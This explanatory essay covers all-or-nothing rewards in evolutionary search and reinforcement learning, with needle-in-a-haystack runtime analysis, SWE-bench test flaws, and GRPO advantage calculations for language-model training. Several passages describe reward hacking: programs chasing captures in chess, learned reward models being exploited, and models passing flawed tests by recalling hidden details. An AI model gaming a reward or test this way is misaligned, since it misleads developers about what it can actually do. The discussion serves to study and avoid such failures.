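# How all-or-nothing rewards affect search and the solutions it finds

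## What an all-or-nothing reward is and why designers use one

An all-or-nothing reward is a score of 1 for complete success at a task and 0 for anything else, however close. Engineers use such scores in many kinds of *search*, meaning any process that proposes candidates, scores them and uses the scores to choose the next ones. One kind is simulated evolution, in which a program breeds designs or controllers over many generations and keeps the better ones. Another is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring a high score. AI companies now use reinforcement learning to train language models on mathematics and programming. The score is called a *reward* in reinforcement learning and *fitness* in simulated evolution, but it has the same role in both, as Paolo (2022) notes in *Learning in Sparse Rewards settings through Quality-Diversity algorithms*,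 a doctoral thesis that applies evolutionary methods to reinforcement-learning problems. Both kinds of search struggle when nearly everything they try scores 0, because the scores then don't distinguish near misses from hopeless attempts.

One example is a lock with 20 two-position switches that opens only when all 20 are right. Only one of the $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ settings opens it, and a setting with 19 switches right leaves it locked, just as a setting with none right does. Each try at the lock is an *attempt*. The bolt is the *verifier*, the program or rule that decides whether an attempt succeeded. A *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action, which for the lock can be just 20 numbers, one probability per switch. The *pass rate*, p, is the probability that one attempt succeeds. It is one in 1,048,576 for a policy that tosses a fair coin for every switch, and $0.9^{20}$,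 or about 12%, for a policy that gets each switch right nine times in ten.

Researchers use problems similar to this lock as tests. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent that flips one bit at a time in a row of n bits and receives a reward of −1 at every step until the row matches a target. Unlike someone picking the lock, the agent can see the target, which changes from one round to the next. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026), a language model has to produce one exact film quotation and earns its reward only if its response contains the whole string.

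### Two kinds of search

An evolutionary search of the lock might begin with a population of 100 random settings. It scores each one, keeps some, copies those with small random changes, and scores the copies in turn. The random changes are called *mutation*. For example, each switch might flip with a probability of one in 20. Choosing which settings to keep is called *selection*, and it favours those with higher fitness. Many systems also mix the settings of two parents. Neither mutation nor mixing uses the reward, as Paolo points out, so only selection can steer the search towards better settings. If fitness counted the correct switches, a setting with 13 right would leave more copies than a setting with 9, and the population would improve. If all 100 settings score 0, selection can't favour any of them, and the population drifts at random.

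Policy-gradient learning trains a single policy, usually a neural network, whose parameters set the probability of each possible output. The method samples a batch of attempts, has the verifier score them, and adjusts the parameters to make attempts with above-average scores more probable and the others less so. If one attempt in a batch opens the lock with switch 7 up, the update raises the probability of "up" for switch 7 and of that attempt's settings for the other 19 switches. In a language model, each action is the choice of the next token (a word or a piece of one), and an attempt is a complete response. The method needs only the score, not a formula for how the score depends on the output, so a compiler or an answer-checker can serve as the verifier. Clay and colleagues stress that training a language model starts from a *base model* that already makes some responses far more likely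 than others.

### Sparse, delayed, deceptive and noisy rewards

Papers on this subject mostly use the word "sparse", which doesn't mean the same thing as "all-or-nothing". All-or-nothing describes the values a reward can take, while sparse describes how often the search finds a nonzero reward. Paolo gives the example of a search-and-rescue robot that earns a reward for each person it finds. The reward is graded, because finding ten people earns more than finding two, but it is also sparse, because over a large empty area the robot earns nothing for most of what it does. The lock's reward is always 0 or 1, but it isn't sparse for the policy with the 12% pass rate, which opens the lock about once in every eight attempts, often enough to learn from. Sparsity therefore depends on the searcher as well as the task, and a reward can stop being sparse as the searcher improves, even if the verifier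 stays the same.

A delayed reward arrives some time after the actions that earned it. In the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), Pan, Liang and Lin define an outcome-level reward as one that is zero at every step except the last, where the complete response receives a number. That number need not be 0 or 1. A video game that gives its score at the end, 3,400 points for one play and 5,100 for the next, has a delayed but graded reward. The learner can tell which play was better, though not which moves earned the points. Pan, Liang and Lin call outcome-level signals "entirely sparse" because they count time steps, while other writers count attempts, so the meaning of "sparse" depends on the paper. Delay matters much less to an evolutionary search, which scores each candidate only after its run ends anyway.

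Deceptive rewards rank the failures in an order that leads away from the solution. For example, a lock with 20 switches might give one point for every switch in the *wrong* position and 100 points for opening. A search that follows the scores will move towards the setting with all 20 switches wrong, which scores 20 points. Flipping any one switch from there lowers the score to 19, so the search stays there. Paolo warns in general terms of badly designed fitness functions that lead a search astray or into dead ends. An all-or-nothing reward cannot mislead a search among the failures, because it gives them all the same score. That makes it the better reward for this lock, even though it gives the search no direction.

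With a noisy reward, the same candidate can score differently on different tries. Suppose the lock is worn and slips open once in every 10,000 wrong attempts. Someone guessing at random would then see more than a hundred false openings for each true one. Trying the same setting again would usually reveal a false opening, though it takes extra attempts. Without noise, retrying a setting that scored zero gives no new information. Clay and colleagues test an extreme case by training models on rewards drawn at random between 0 and 1, whatever the response. Such a reward is all noise, but it is neither sparse nor all-or-nothing.

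### Why near-solutions earn nothing

Some tasks are conjunctive, meaning that every part must be right at once. A proof is invalid if one step is false, and the lock is designed to open only when every switch is correct. Such tasks don't strictly require an all-or-nothing reward, because a designer who knew the lock's combination could give a twentieth of a point for each correct switch. Andrychowicz and colleagues describe a similar reward for their bit-flipping problem, based on the distance between the current row and the target. They acknowledge that it solves the toy problem but doubt that the approach carries over easily to complicated ones. Counting the lock's correct switches requires knowing the combination, which makes the search unnecessary. A verifier requires much less knowledge because it only has to recognise success.

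The verifier may also check less than the full task. One problem that Clay and colleagues use, from an American mathematics competition called the AIME, is to find the number of integer pairs that satisfy an equation. The checker compares only the final answer, which is 117, so a careful derivation that ends at 116 because of a slip in the last line receives 0, while a muddled one that reaches 117 receives 1. The standard for a proof is stricter, because the reasoning must also be correct.

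In other tasks the underlying quantity varies smoothly, but the reward depends only on whether it passes a threshold. In the robot-arm experiments of Andrychowicz and colleagues, the arm has to push a box to a target position, and the push counts as a success if the box is within a fixed tolerance of the target. A box just outside the tolerance scores the same as a box the arm never touched. The distance is available in the simulator, so the threshold is a choice. On physical equipment it may be closer to a necessity. Paolo, discussing a similar task with a puck, observes that a reward based on distance would require a more complex set-up to measure the puck's position precisely at every time step.

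Designers also withhold partial credit on purpose, partly to prevent *reward hacking*, in which a search collects the reward without doing what the designer wanted. Chess is the standard example. *3.2 Goals and Rewards*, a set of online notes on reinforcement learning, recommends +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with nothing for captured pieces, because a program rewarded for captures may pursue them even when that loses the game. The Chinese company DeepSeek applied similar reasoning to language models. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using fixed rules wherever possible, checking mathematical answers directly and running code against test cases, because the company considered such checks hard to manipulate. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used no neural reward models for reasoning tasks, because the company had observed that they invite reward hacking in large-scale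 training.

DeepSeek's decision ruled out learned judges, including those that score only the final result, but it did not rule out partial credit, which a fixed rule can also give. Its own reward was not strictly all-or-nothing, because it added a reward for correct formatting with the same weight as the reward for a correct answer. A well-formatted wrong answer could therefore earn something. This probably matters only early in training. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of efforts to replicate the model, mentions one project in which the format reward reached its maximum within about 60 training steps. Once nearly every attempt earns the format reward, attempts differ in total reward only by whether the answer is correct.

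Designers also refuse partial credit because it can impose their own idea of the solution. To reward intermediate steps, a designer has to decide in advance what those steps are. Andrychowicz and colleagues cite an earlier project in which teaching a robot to stack one brick on another took a cost function with five terms, each of which had to be carefully weighted. They add that this kind of engineering doesn't help when nobody knows what good behaviour would look like. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017) makes the related point that a designed reward may bias the policy towards worse behaviour, and offers a binary reward as the alternative. *Robotic Lever Manipulation using Hindsight Experience Replay and Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) describes a dilemma in which the agent learns slowly or not at all if the reward is too sparse, but the designer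 may already have specified the behaviour if it is too frequent. These are practitioners' judgements more than measurements, but the worry is reasonable wherever a search is meant to find something its designer had not thought of.

### When the verifier is wrong

A correct solution can also earn nothing if the verifier wrongly rejects it. The best-documented cases come from SWE-bench, a collection of programming tasks taken from real repairs to 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of the fault and the code from before the repair. It never sees the tests, and it must pass all of them, both those that check the repair and those that check that nothing else has broken. In 2024 OpenAI had experts screen 1,699 of these tasks for unfair tests and unclear descriptions, and published 500 that passed the screening as SWE-bench Verified.

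The screening missed many flawed tasks. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) reports a new audit of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. According to the summary, at least 59.4% of the tasks had flawed tests that reject correct solutions, though the detailed account describes material problems in the tests, the task description or both. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that the description left open. One task asked for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints, but its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description didn't request. One of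 these tasks describes a single fault in a mathematical function, while its tests cover three. Another 5.1% had assorted other problems.

The 59.4% applies to tasks that a strong model often failed, where one would expect more bad tests. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full 500, and OpenAI did not audit the rest. On the affected tasks, the same correct repair fails every time, so rerunning the tests does not help as it would with a noisy reward. A model can pass if it already knows the hidden detail. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In a task from the web framework Django, the tests required a parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model recalled it from the release notes in its written reasoning. SWE-bench is used to evaluate finished models, but a search rewarded by tests like these would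 favour the same kind of recall over sound repair.

OpenAI at first recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, but has since withdrawn the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. Software agents supervised by a researcher counted 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and human engineers counted 249 (34.1%). Some of these tasks reject correct repairs, while others have tests that check too little and so pass incomplete ones. The engineers named lenient tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong published the day after OpenAI's original recommendation, had already reported lenient tests as a common fault in a sample of 100 tasks. It also describes a task whose tests make both errors. The original programmers had written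 an "is not one of" operator that behaved like "is one of", and the benchmark copied the tests from before they corrected it, so the correct operator scores 0 and the faulty one scores 1.

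## How long a search takes when only the complete solution scores

### Blind search

Suppose that one of N candidates scores 1 and all the others score 0, which makes the task a *needle-in-a-haystack problem*. The simplest search draws a candidate at random, tests it, and draws again from the full set if it fails. Each draw succeeds with probability 1/N. Let E be the expected number of draws. The first draw costs 1, and with probability 1 − 1/N the search is then back where it started, so

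$$E = 1 + \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)E, \quad \text{which gives} \quad E = N.$$

The lock with 20 switches takes an average of 1,048,576 draws to open. Half of searches finish within about 727,000 draws, and 37% are still running after 1,048,576. By the same algebra, any policy with a fixed pass rate p needs an average of 1/p attempts to succeed.

A search that never repeats a failed candidate still needs about half as many tests on average as one that may repeat them. The target is equally likely to be at any position in the order the search follows, so the expected number of tests is (N + 1)/2, or 524,288.5 for the lock.

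Each extra switch doubles both figures. At a billion tries per second, drawing with replacement takes an average of about a thousandth of a second to open a 20-switch lock and about 585 years to open a 64-switch lock. Imada (2007), in *Hinton & Nowlan's computational Baldwin effect revisit*, timed random searches for needles of different lengths, partly to re-examine Hinton and Nowlan's well-known 20-gene model of learning and evolution. Twenty bits was just short of the length at which search times rose sharply, and none of his searches found a needle longer than about 25 bits in a reasonable time. A computer a thousand times faster would raise that limit by only about ten bits.

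### Why no cleverer rule helps

A search rule can use past scores to choose the next candidate, but in a needle problem every score before the first success is 0. The rule receives the same zeros wherever the needle is, so its list of candidates could be written out in advance. If the needle is equally likely to be any of the N candidates, its average position on any such list is at least (N + 1)/2. A rule that makes random choices is equivalent to picking one of these lists at random, so the same bound applies.

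The *black-box complexity* of a problem is the smallest expected number of tests that any search rule can guarantee. Doerr (2018), in *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics*, shows that it never exceeds (N + 1)/2 for N candidates, because testing them in random order without repeats always achieves that. For a needle of n bits, N is $2^n$ and the complexity equals this bound, $2^{n-1} + 0.5$. *Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory* (2021) points out that no hill climber, evolutionary algorithm or ant-colony method can therefore solve the needle problem in less than exponential expected time.

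The proof assumes that the searcher doesn't know where the needle is. Doerr notes that a single known function has a black-box complexity of one, because some search rule tries the right answer first. If a burglar knows that the combination is one of 1,000 settings, the expected number of tries falls to 500.5. Prior knowledge can therefore shorten the search greatly, but failed attempts can't provide that knowledge.

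The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, extend this result to graded scores. Averaged over every possible way of assigning scores to candidates, all rules that never repeat a candidate perform equally well, because under such an average the scores already seen carry no information about the rest. For example, a lock might show a random number between 0 and 19 for each wrong setting and 20 for the right one. These scores rank the wrong settings in an order unrelated to the combination, so they don't change the expected length of the search. A graded score helps only if it is related to where the solution lies, as when settings that share many switches with the solution score higher. Most practical problems have some regularity of this kind, so the theorems don't imply that all search methods are equally good in practice.

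### The lock with partial credit

To see how much partial credit is worth, keep the search rule fixed and change only the score. In each round, the search redraws at random every part of the lock that has not yet earned credit, and it leaves the credited parts alone. Suppose there are m parts and a redraw gets any one of them right with probability q. After t rounds a given part is still wrong with probability $(1-q)^t$, so all m parts are right with probability $(1-(1-q)^t)^m$. Adding up the probabilities that the search is still unfinished after 0, 1, 2, … rounds gives the expected number of rounds:

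$$E = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\left[1 - \left(1 - (1-q)^t\right)^m\right].$$

| What earns credit | Parts (m) | Chance per redraw (q) | Expected rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 switches together | 1 | 1/1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |
| Each block of ten | 2 | 1/1,024 | about 1,536 |
| Each block of five | 4 | 1/32 | about 66 |
| Each switch | 20 | 1/2 | about 5.7 |

Most of the reduction in the expected wait comes from dividing the lock in two. Without partial credit, both halves must be correct in the same round, so their probabilities multiply. With credit for each half, the search keeps whichever half is correct first, and the expected wait drops by a factor of nearly 700. Further divisions save less time, and by the last row the wait is already short.

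These figures depend on a generous assumption, which is that the score identifies the correct parts. Often a score gives only a total. If the lock displays "13" when 13 switches are right, the search can't tell which 13 to keep, and redrawing all 20 would throw the progress away. It has to make small changes and compare totals instead. Flipping one switch raises the total by one if the switch was wrong and lowers it by one if it was right. A systematic search that flips the switches in turn, undoing each flip that lowers the total, opens the lock within 21 tries. Flipping a randomly chosen switch each time takes longer, because the search often picks one that is already right. Starting with ten switches wrong, it needs an average of

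$$\frac{20}{10} + \frac{20}{9} + \dots + \frac{20}{1} \approx 58.6$$

flips. That is about ten times the wait with credit for each identified switch, but still tiny compared with a million.

Better-chosen tests can shorten the search further. *Ranking-Based Black-Box Complexity* (2011) cites a result that, when the score is the number of correct switches, the best possible number of tests for n switches grows only as n/log n. It can be smaller than n because one test can reveal something about many switches at once. Doerr explains such limits in terms of information: a 20-switch combination takes 20 bits to specify, and no test yields more bits than its possible answers can encode. The score of a first random setting yields about 3.2 bits on average. An answer of "open" or "not open" could yield one bit only if the two were equally likely. On the first try at the lock, "not open" is almost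 certain, so the expected yield is about 0.00002 bits.

### Simon's safe

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Herbert Simon (1962) uses the example of a safe to explain how complicated things can arise in a limited time. The safe has ten dials, each with 100 settings, so there are $100^{10}$ combinations. A blind search would have to try about half of them on average, or fifty billion billion. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks when it reaches its correct setting, a burglar can set the dials separately. This takes an average of 50 tries per dial, or about 500 in total.

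Simon compares the clicks to the signs of progress that guide someone proving a theorem. A mathematician tries various transformations, follows the ones that seem to lead towards the goal and drops the others. Simon says previous experience also guides a search, because it lets a solver start with paths that worked on similar problems.

Simon's other example is a parable about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Tempus's unfinished watch falls apart whenever he stops to answer the telephone. Hora builds stable subassemblies of about ten pieces, so he loses only the one he is working on. If there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time a part is added, Simon estimates that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora to finish a watch. This estimate is rough, and an exact calculation under the same assumptions gives a factor closer to 2,000.

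Simon did not claim to know which example better describes biological evolution. He thought the watchmaker example gave a very conservative estimate of the savings, because the parts always come together in the right order. The safe example might exaggerate the savings, because it treats every combination as equally probable. The defective safe also differs from practical search in that it clicks only for correct settings, whereas a sign of progress in a proof can be wrong.

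### Standard test functions

Researchers in evolutionary computation study running times on a few artificial functions that score strings of n bits. They most often analyse the *(1+1) EA*, an evolutionary algorithm with one parent and one child. It copies the current string, flips each bit of the copy with probability 1/n, and keeps the copy if it scores at least as well as the original. A simpler method, *randomized local search*, flips exactly one randomly chosen bit each time.

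*OneMax* scores a string by its number of 1s, like the lock that displays how many switches are right. *Running Time Analysis of the (1+1)-EA for OneMax and LeadingOnes* (2017) gives the (1+1) EA's expected time on a string of n bits as proportional to n log n. The logarithm arises because when only a few wrong bits remain, a random mutation is unlikely to flip one of them.

*LeadingOnes* counts only the 1s before the first 0, so the string 1101111 scores 2. It resembles a task in which correct later steps earn nothing until all the earlier ones are correct. According to *The (1+1) Elitist Black-Box Complexity of LeadingOnes* (2016), Günter Rudolph designed it to refute Heinz Mühlenbein's conjecture that the (1+1) EA needs only about n log n steps on every *unimodal* (single-peaked) function. Rudolph's experiments suggested that the algorithm needs about n² steps on LeadingOnes, and a proof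 followed.

To improve a string with i leading 1s, a mutation must flip the first 0 and leave the i bits before it unchanged. If each bit flips with probability p, this happens with probability $p(1-p)^i$. The later bits have not affected the score, so they are random, and the next bit is already a 1 half the time when the search reaches it. *Lower Bounds from Fitness Levels Made Easy* (2021) shows that the search therefore skips each level with probability one half, which gives a total time for n bits of about 0.86n² when p = 1/n. *Towards a More Practice-Aware Runtime Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018) finds that the best mutation rate is about 1.59/n, which lowers the time to 0.77n². Randomized local search takes n²/2. These changes to the search lower the constant, but the time still grows as n² because the function gives credit for the bits in order.

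*Needle* is the all-or-nothing lock. The *Royal Road* functions, which Melanie Mitchell, Stephanie Forrest and John Holland introduced in 1992, give credit for each completed block of bits and none for a partly correct one. In a *Trap* function, the score rises steadily towards one string, but the string at the opposite end has the highest score.

| Function | What earns a higher score | Growth of expected time, (1+1) EA | 20 switches, flipping one at a time |
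|---|---|---|---|
| OneMax | Each correct switch | n log n | about 58 flips |
| LeadingOnes | Each correct switch, in order | n² | 200 flips |
| Royal Road | Each complete block (here of five) | n log n for a fixed block size | about 300 flips |
| Needle | Only the complete solution | 2ⁿ | about 1.1 million flips |
| Trap | Moving away from the solution, then the solution itself | nⁿ | stuck once every switch is wrong |

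### How random drift crosses a plateau

A *plateau* is a set of candidates that are linked by small changes and share the same score. A search that accepts equal scores can move across it. On the all-or-nothing lock, randomized local search accepts every flip until the lock opens, so it takes an unbiased random walk over the settings.

Such a walk is unbiased between settings, yet it tends to drift away from the solution, simply because there are far more settings with about half the switches right. With 10 of 20 right, the next flip is as likely to help as to hurt. With 19 right, the walk has a one-in-20 chance of opening the lock and a 19-in-20 chance of falling back to 18. Doerr and Kelley (2024), in *The Runtime of Random Local Search on the Generalized Needle Problem*, give an exact formula for the expected number of flips needed to get from j correct switches to j + 1:

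$$\frac{\binom{n}{0} + \binom{n}{1} + \dots + \binom{n}{j}}{\binom{n-1}{j}}.$$

For n = 20 and j = 19, the formula gives 1,048,575, so a search with 19 switches right still needs more than a million flips on average to open the lock. Starting with all 20 switches wrong adds only about 6% to that. From 19 right, one walk in 20 opens the lock on its first flip, but the others move away from the solution, and the score doesn't help them return.

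Doerr and Kelley study a generalized Needle in which a setting also wins if it differs from the solution in at most k positions. The number k is the *radius* of the needle, and k = 0 is the ordinary Needle. The total expected time is a sum of the waits above, ending at n − k correct switches and averaged over random starting points:

$$E[T] = \sum_{i=0}^{n-k-1} \binom{n}{i} 2^{-n} \sum_{j=i}^{n-k-1} \frac{\binom{n}{0} + \dots + \binom{n}{j}}{\binom{n-1}{j}}.$$

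The next table evaluates this formula for 20 switches and compares the walk with drawing a completely new setting each time.

| Radius k | Winning settings | Expected draws, new setting each time | Expected flips, random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,048,576 | about 1,111,400 |
| 1 | 21 | about 49,900 | about 62,800 |
| 2 | 211 | about 4,970 | about 7,630 |
| 3 | 1,351 | about 776 | about 1,500 |
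| 5 | 21,700 | about 48 | about 152 |

Allowing a single mistake cuts the walk to about a seventeenth of its length. The score is still all-or-nothing because it doesn't rank failures or successes, but the target is larger. Doerr and Kelley show that for long strings, when the number of mistakes allowed, $k$, is small relative to the string length, $n$, the time approaches $2^n/\binom{n}{k}$. For any fixed $k$ this is still exponential in $n$, so tolerating mistakes isn't enough to make the search for a long solution practical. The walk is also slower than drawing new settings in every row, because it keeps returning to the neighbourhood it has just left.

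Drift is still much faster than staying at one setting. A (1+1) EA that accepted only strict improvements would keep its first setting until a single mutation corrected every wrong switch. With ten of 20 switches wrong, that mutation would have to flip exactly those ten, which would take about 17 trillion rounds on average.

Royal Road functions split one large plateau into several small ones by giving credit for each completed block of bits. The original version has 64 bits in eight blocks of eight. Doerr and Kelley's formula gives an average of 301 flips to complete a single block of eight. The whole string takes roughly 6,500 flips, because a randomly chosen flip falls in a given block only one time in eight and the search isn't finished until the slowest block is complete. Without credit for the blocks, it would take more than $2^{64}$ flips (about 18 billion billion).

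### Graded scores that mislead or slow a search

A graded score is not always better than an all-or-nothing one. The deceptive lock described earlier, which rewards wrong switches, is a Trap function. A (1+1) EA will almost always reach the state where all 20 switches are wrong. From there, only a mutation that flips every switch at once can raise the score, and its probability is $(1/20)^{20}$. The expected wait is about $10^{26}$ rounds, compared with about a million for blind search. Some methods, such as novelty search, avoid the trap by selecting for new behaviour instead of a higher score.

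A search can also be slow when the score is accurate. A *fitness landscape* consists of the candidates, the small changes that link them, and the fitness of each. A *local peak* is a candidate that no single change improves. In *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, Kaznatcheev (2013) studies how long evolution takes to reach a local peak. He uses the NK model, in which each of n genes makes a contribution to fitness that depends on its own state and on K other genes. With K as low as 2, some landscapes contain starting points from which every uphill path to a local peak is exponentially long. This challenges an assumption among biologists, who have often worried that evolution might get stuck on a low peak but taken for granted that it reaches some peak fairly quickly.

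Kaznatcheev's second result covers more than hill climbing. It depends on a standard but unproven assumption in computer science, that some problems of finding a local peak have no polynomial-time algorithm. If that is true, no evolutionary process can reach a local peak in polynomial time on every NK landscape with K = 2, even with large populations, sexual recombination and random drift. He also describes landscapes with only one peak, where every starting point has an uphill path to the peak of fewer than n steps. An evolving population that moves to a random fitter neighbour at each step still takes time exponential in the cube root of n, because it keeps taking longer routes.

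These are worst-case results, so they don't establish that natural or engineered landscapes are typically this hard to search. Kaznatcheev notes that most complete experimental landscapes covered only four or five genes. In *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014) reach a similar conclusion with a different model. They find that adaptation takes exponential time on many landscapes, even when selection favours the target over a broad region.

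Even a landscape whose variables interact in a simple way can have this problem. Cohen, Jeavons and colleagues (2026), in *Binary constraints on one additional variable can create exponential ascents*, represent a landscape as a network, with a link between two variables if the effect of one depends on the other. If the network is a tree of n switches, no uphill path is longer than n(n + 1)/2 steps, which is 210 for 20 switches. They also build a slightly more complicated network, made of triangles that share one central variable. With 101 variables, it has an uphill path of 335,544,311 steps, but from any starting point, another uphill path reaches a peak in at most 302. The time to reach a peak in this landscape therefore depends heavily on which improvements the search takes. In other landscapes, which Cohen and colleagues review, every uphill path from a certain starting point is exponentially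 long, so the search is slow whichever improvements it takes.

A long climb requires a score with an enormous number of levels, because every step must raise the score. A score that counts 20 correct switches can rise at most 20 times, and one that rewards only complete success can rise only once. With a coarse score, a search spends its time on plateaus between improvements, while with a very fine score it can make millions of improvements too small to matter.

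## Why policy-gradient training stalls when no attempt succeeds

### From a score to an update

A short formula shows how policy-gradient training uses the score. Let $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a policy with parameters θ gives the response y to the task x, and let R(y) be the reward for that response. The gradient of the average reward J, which is the direction of change that raises J fastest, is

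$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ points in the direction that makes y more probable, and the reward scales the step. In practice, the method averages the product of the two over its batch of attempts. For a language model, the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the reward multiplies the gradient of every token's log-probability.

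The lock with 20 switches shows how weak this signal can be. Suppose each switch has one parameter, which sets the probability q of the right position through a logistic function. Each attempt changes the parameter by the reward times 1 − q if the switch was right, and by the reward times −q if it was wrong. Only successful attempts have a nonzero reward, and in those every switch is right, so the average change is p(1 − q), where p is the pass rate. This average is about 0.0000005 for a policy that sets each switch at random. For a policy that sets each switch correctly nine times in ten, it is 0.012, about 25,000 times as much. The true gradient is therefore close to zero when the pass rate is low. In a training run, the gradient estimate from every batch is exactly zero until an attempt succeeds.

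Most methods subtract a *baseline*, such as the average score, from the reward. Subtracting a constant doesn't change the expected gradient, but a well-chosen one makes the estimate less noisy. The reward minus the baseline is the *advantage*, and its sign determines whether the update makes an attempt more or less probable.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), takes its baseline from a group of G attempts at the same task. If the attempts score $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of attempt i is

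$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)},$$

and every token in the attempt gets this value. Some versions leave out the division by the standard deviation. When rewards are 0 or 1, the advantages depend only on the fraction s of the group that succeeded, as *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) points out:

$$A_{\text{success}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-s}{s}}, \qquad A_{\text{failure}} = -\sqrt{\frac{s}{1-s}}.$$

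If one attempt in eight succeeds, it gets an advantage of 2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. If four succeed, each success gets 1 and each failure gets −1.

### A group of equal scores

If all eight attempts fail, each scores 0 and the group mean is 0, so each reward minus the mean is also 0. The standard deviation is 0 as well, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Every advantage is then 0, and so is the gradient for every token. Eight successes give the same result, because each reward is 1 and so is the mean.

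Scoring failures at −1 instead of 0 doesn't help. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, uses +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. A group of eight failures then has a mean of −1, so each attempt's advantage is −1 − (−1) = 0. Advantages in mixed groups don't change either, because moving from 0 and 1 to −1 and +1 doubles both the differences from the mean and the standard deviation they are divided by.

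In a policy gradient without a baseline, scoring failures −1 and successes 0 makes each failure push the policy away from whatever it tried. This helps on a lock with one switch, where moving away from "down" means moving towards "up". On a lock with 20 switches, a failed setting might have had 19 right, and the penalty pushes against all 20. Over many attempts these pushes almost cancel, leaving the fair-coin policy with an average push of 0.0000005 per switch, the same as with rewards of 0 and 1. Each push has size 0.5, so it takes about a trillion attempts for the average to be as large as its sampling error. With rewards of 0 and 1 it takes about a million, because failures add no noise.

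PPO, an older method that GRPO simplifies, uses a second network's prediction of the reward as its baseline. Early errors in the prediction can produce nonzero advantages even if every attempt fails. Once the network learns to predict failure everywhere, those advantages also disappear.

A zero advantage removes only the part of the update that comes from the reward. Many GRPO runs also include a *KL penalty*, which pulls the policy back towards the model it started from and can still change the parameters. The reported loss may therefore keep changing while the policy learns nothing about the task.

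### How often groups are uniform

If a task has pass rate p, all eight attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^8$. The next table gives this probability and the share of groups that contain both successes and failures. It also gives the average information in one verdict,

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

measured in bits.

| Pass rate (p) | All eight fail | Mixed groups | Attempts per mixed group | Bits per verdict |
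|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99.2% | 0.8% | about 1,000 | 0.011 |
| 0.01 | 92.3% | 7.7% | about 100 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 43.0% | 57.0% | about 14 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 99.2% | about 8 | 1 |
| 0.9 | almost never | 57.0% | about 14 | 0.47 |

At a pass rate of 0.5, only 0.8% of groups have the same result on every attempt, and half of those are all failures and half all successes. At a pass rate of 0.01, a success carries 6.6 bits of information and a failure only about 0.014. Each success is therefore valuable, but the average information per attempt is low because successes are rare.

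Larger groups are more likely to contain a success, but only because they use more attempts. DeepSeekMath sampled 64 responses per question. At a pass rate of 0.01, 53% of such groups would contain no success, which is also the probability that eight separate groups of eight all fail. A lone success does get a larger advantage in a group of 64 than in a group of eight, 7.9 compared with 2.65.

### The case for a 50% pass rate

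Several calculations suggest that training gets the strongest signal from tasks the policy solves half the time. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives four quantities that peak there. The first is the information H(p), where p is the policy's success rate on the task. The second is the probability that a group of N attempts includes both successes and failures, $1 - p^N - (1-p)^N$. The third is the number of pairs of one success and one failure, which is k(N − k) if k attempts succeed. In a group of eight, there are 16 such pairs when four attempts succeed and 7 when only one does. The fourth is the mean squared advantage, $k(N-k)/(N-1)^2$, where an attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the others in its group.

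All four quantities measure how evenly the outcomes are split, so the four arguments are not independent. The mean squared advantage, for example, is the pair count divided by a constant. The argument from advantages also doesn't apply to standard GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. That division makes the mean squared advantage exactly 1 in every group with both successes and failures, however few attempts succeed. Zhu and colleagues train without it.

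Nathan Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards gives larger advantages to questions with nearly all right or nearly all wrong answers. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, calls this a difficulty bias and recommends Dr. GRPO, a variant that leaves out the division. The bias is real but easy to overstate. In a group of eight attempts with one success, the division roughly triples the advantage of the successful attempt, from 0.875 to 2.65. In an evenly split group, it doubles the size of every advantage, from 0.5 to 1. But averaged over all eight attempts, the size of the advantage is still smaller in the group with one success, at 0.66 compared with 1.

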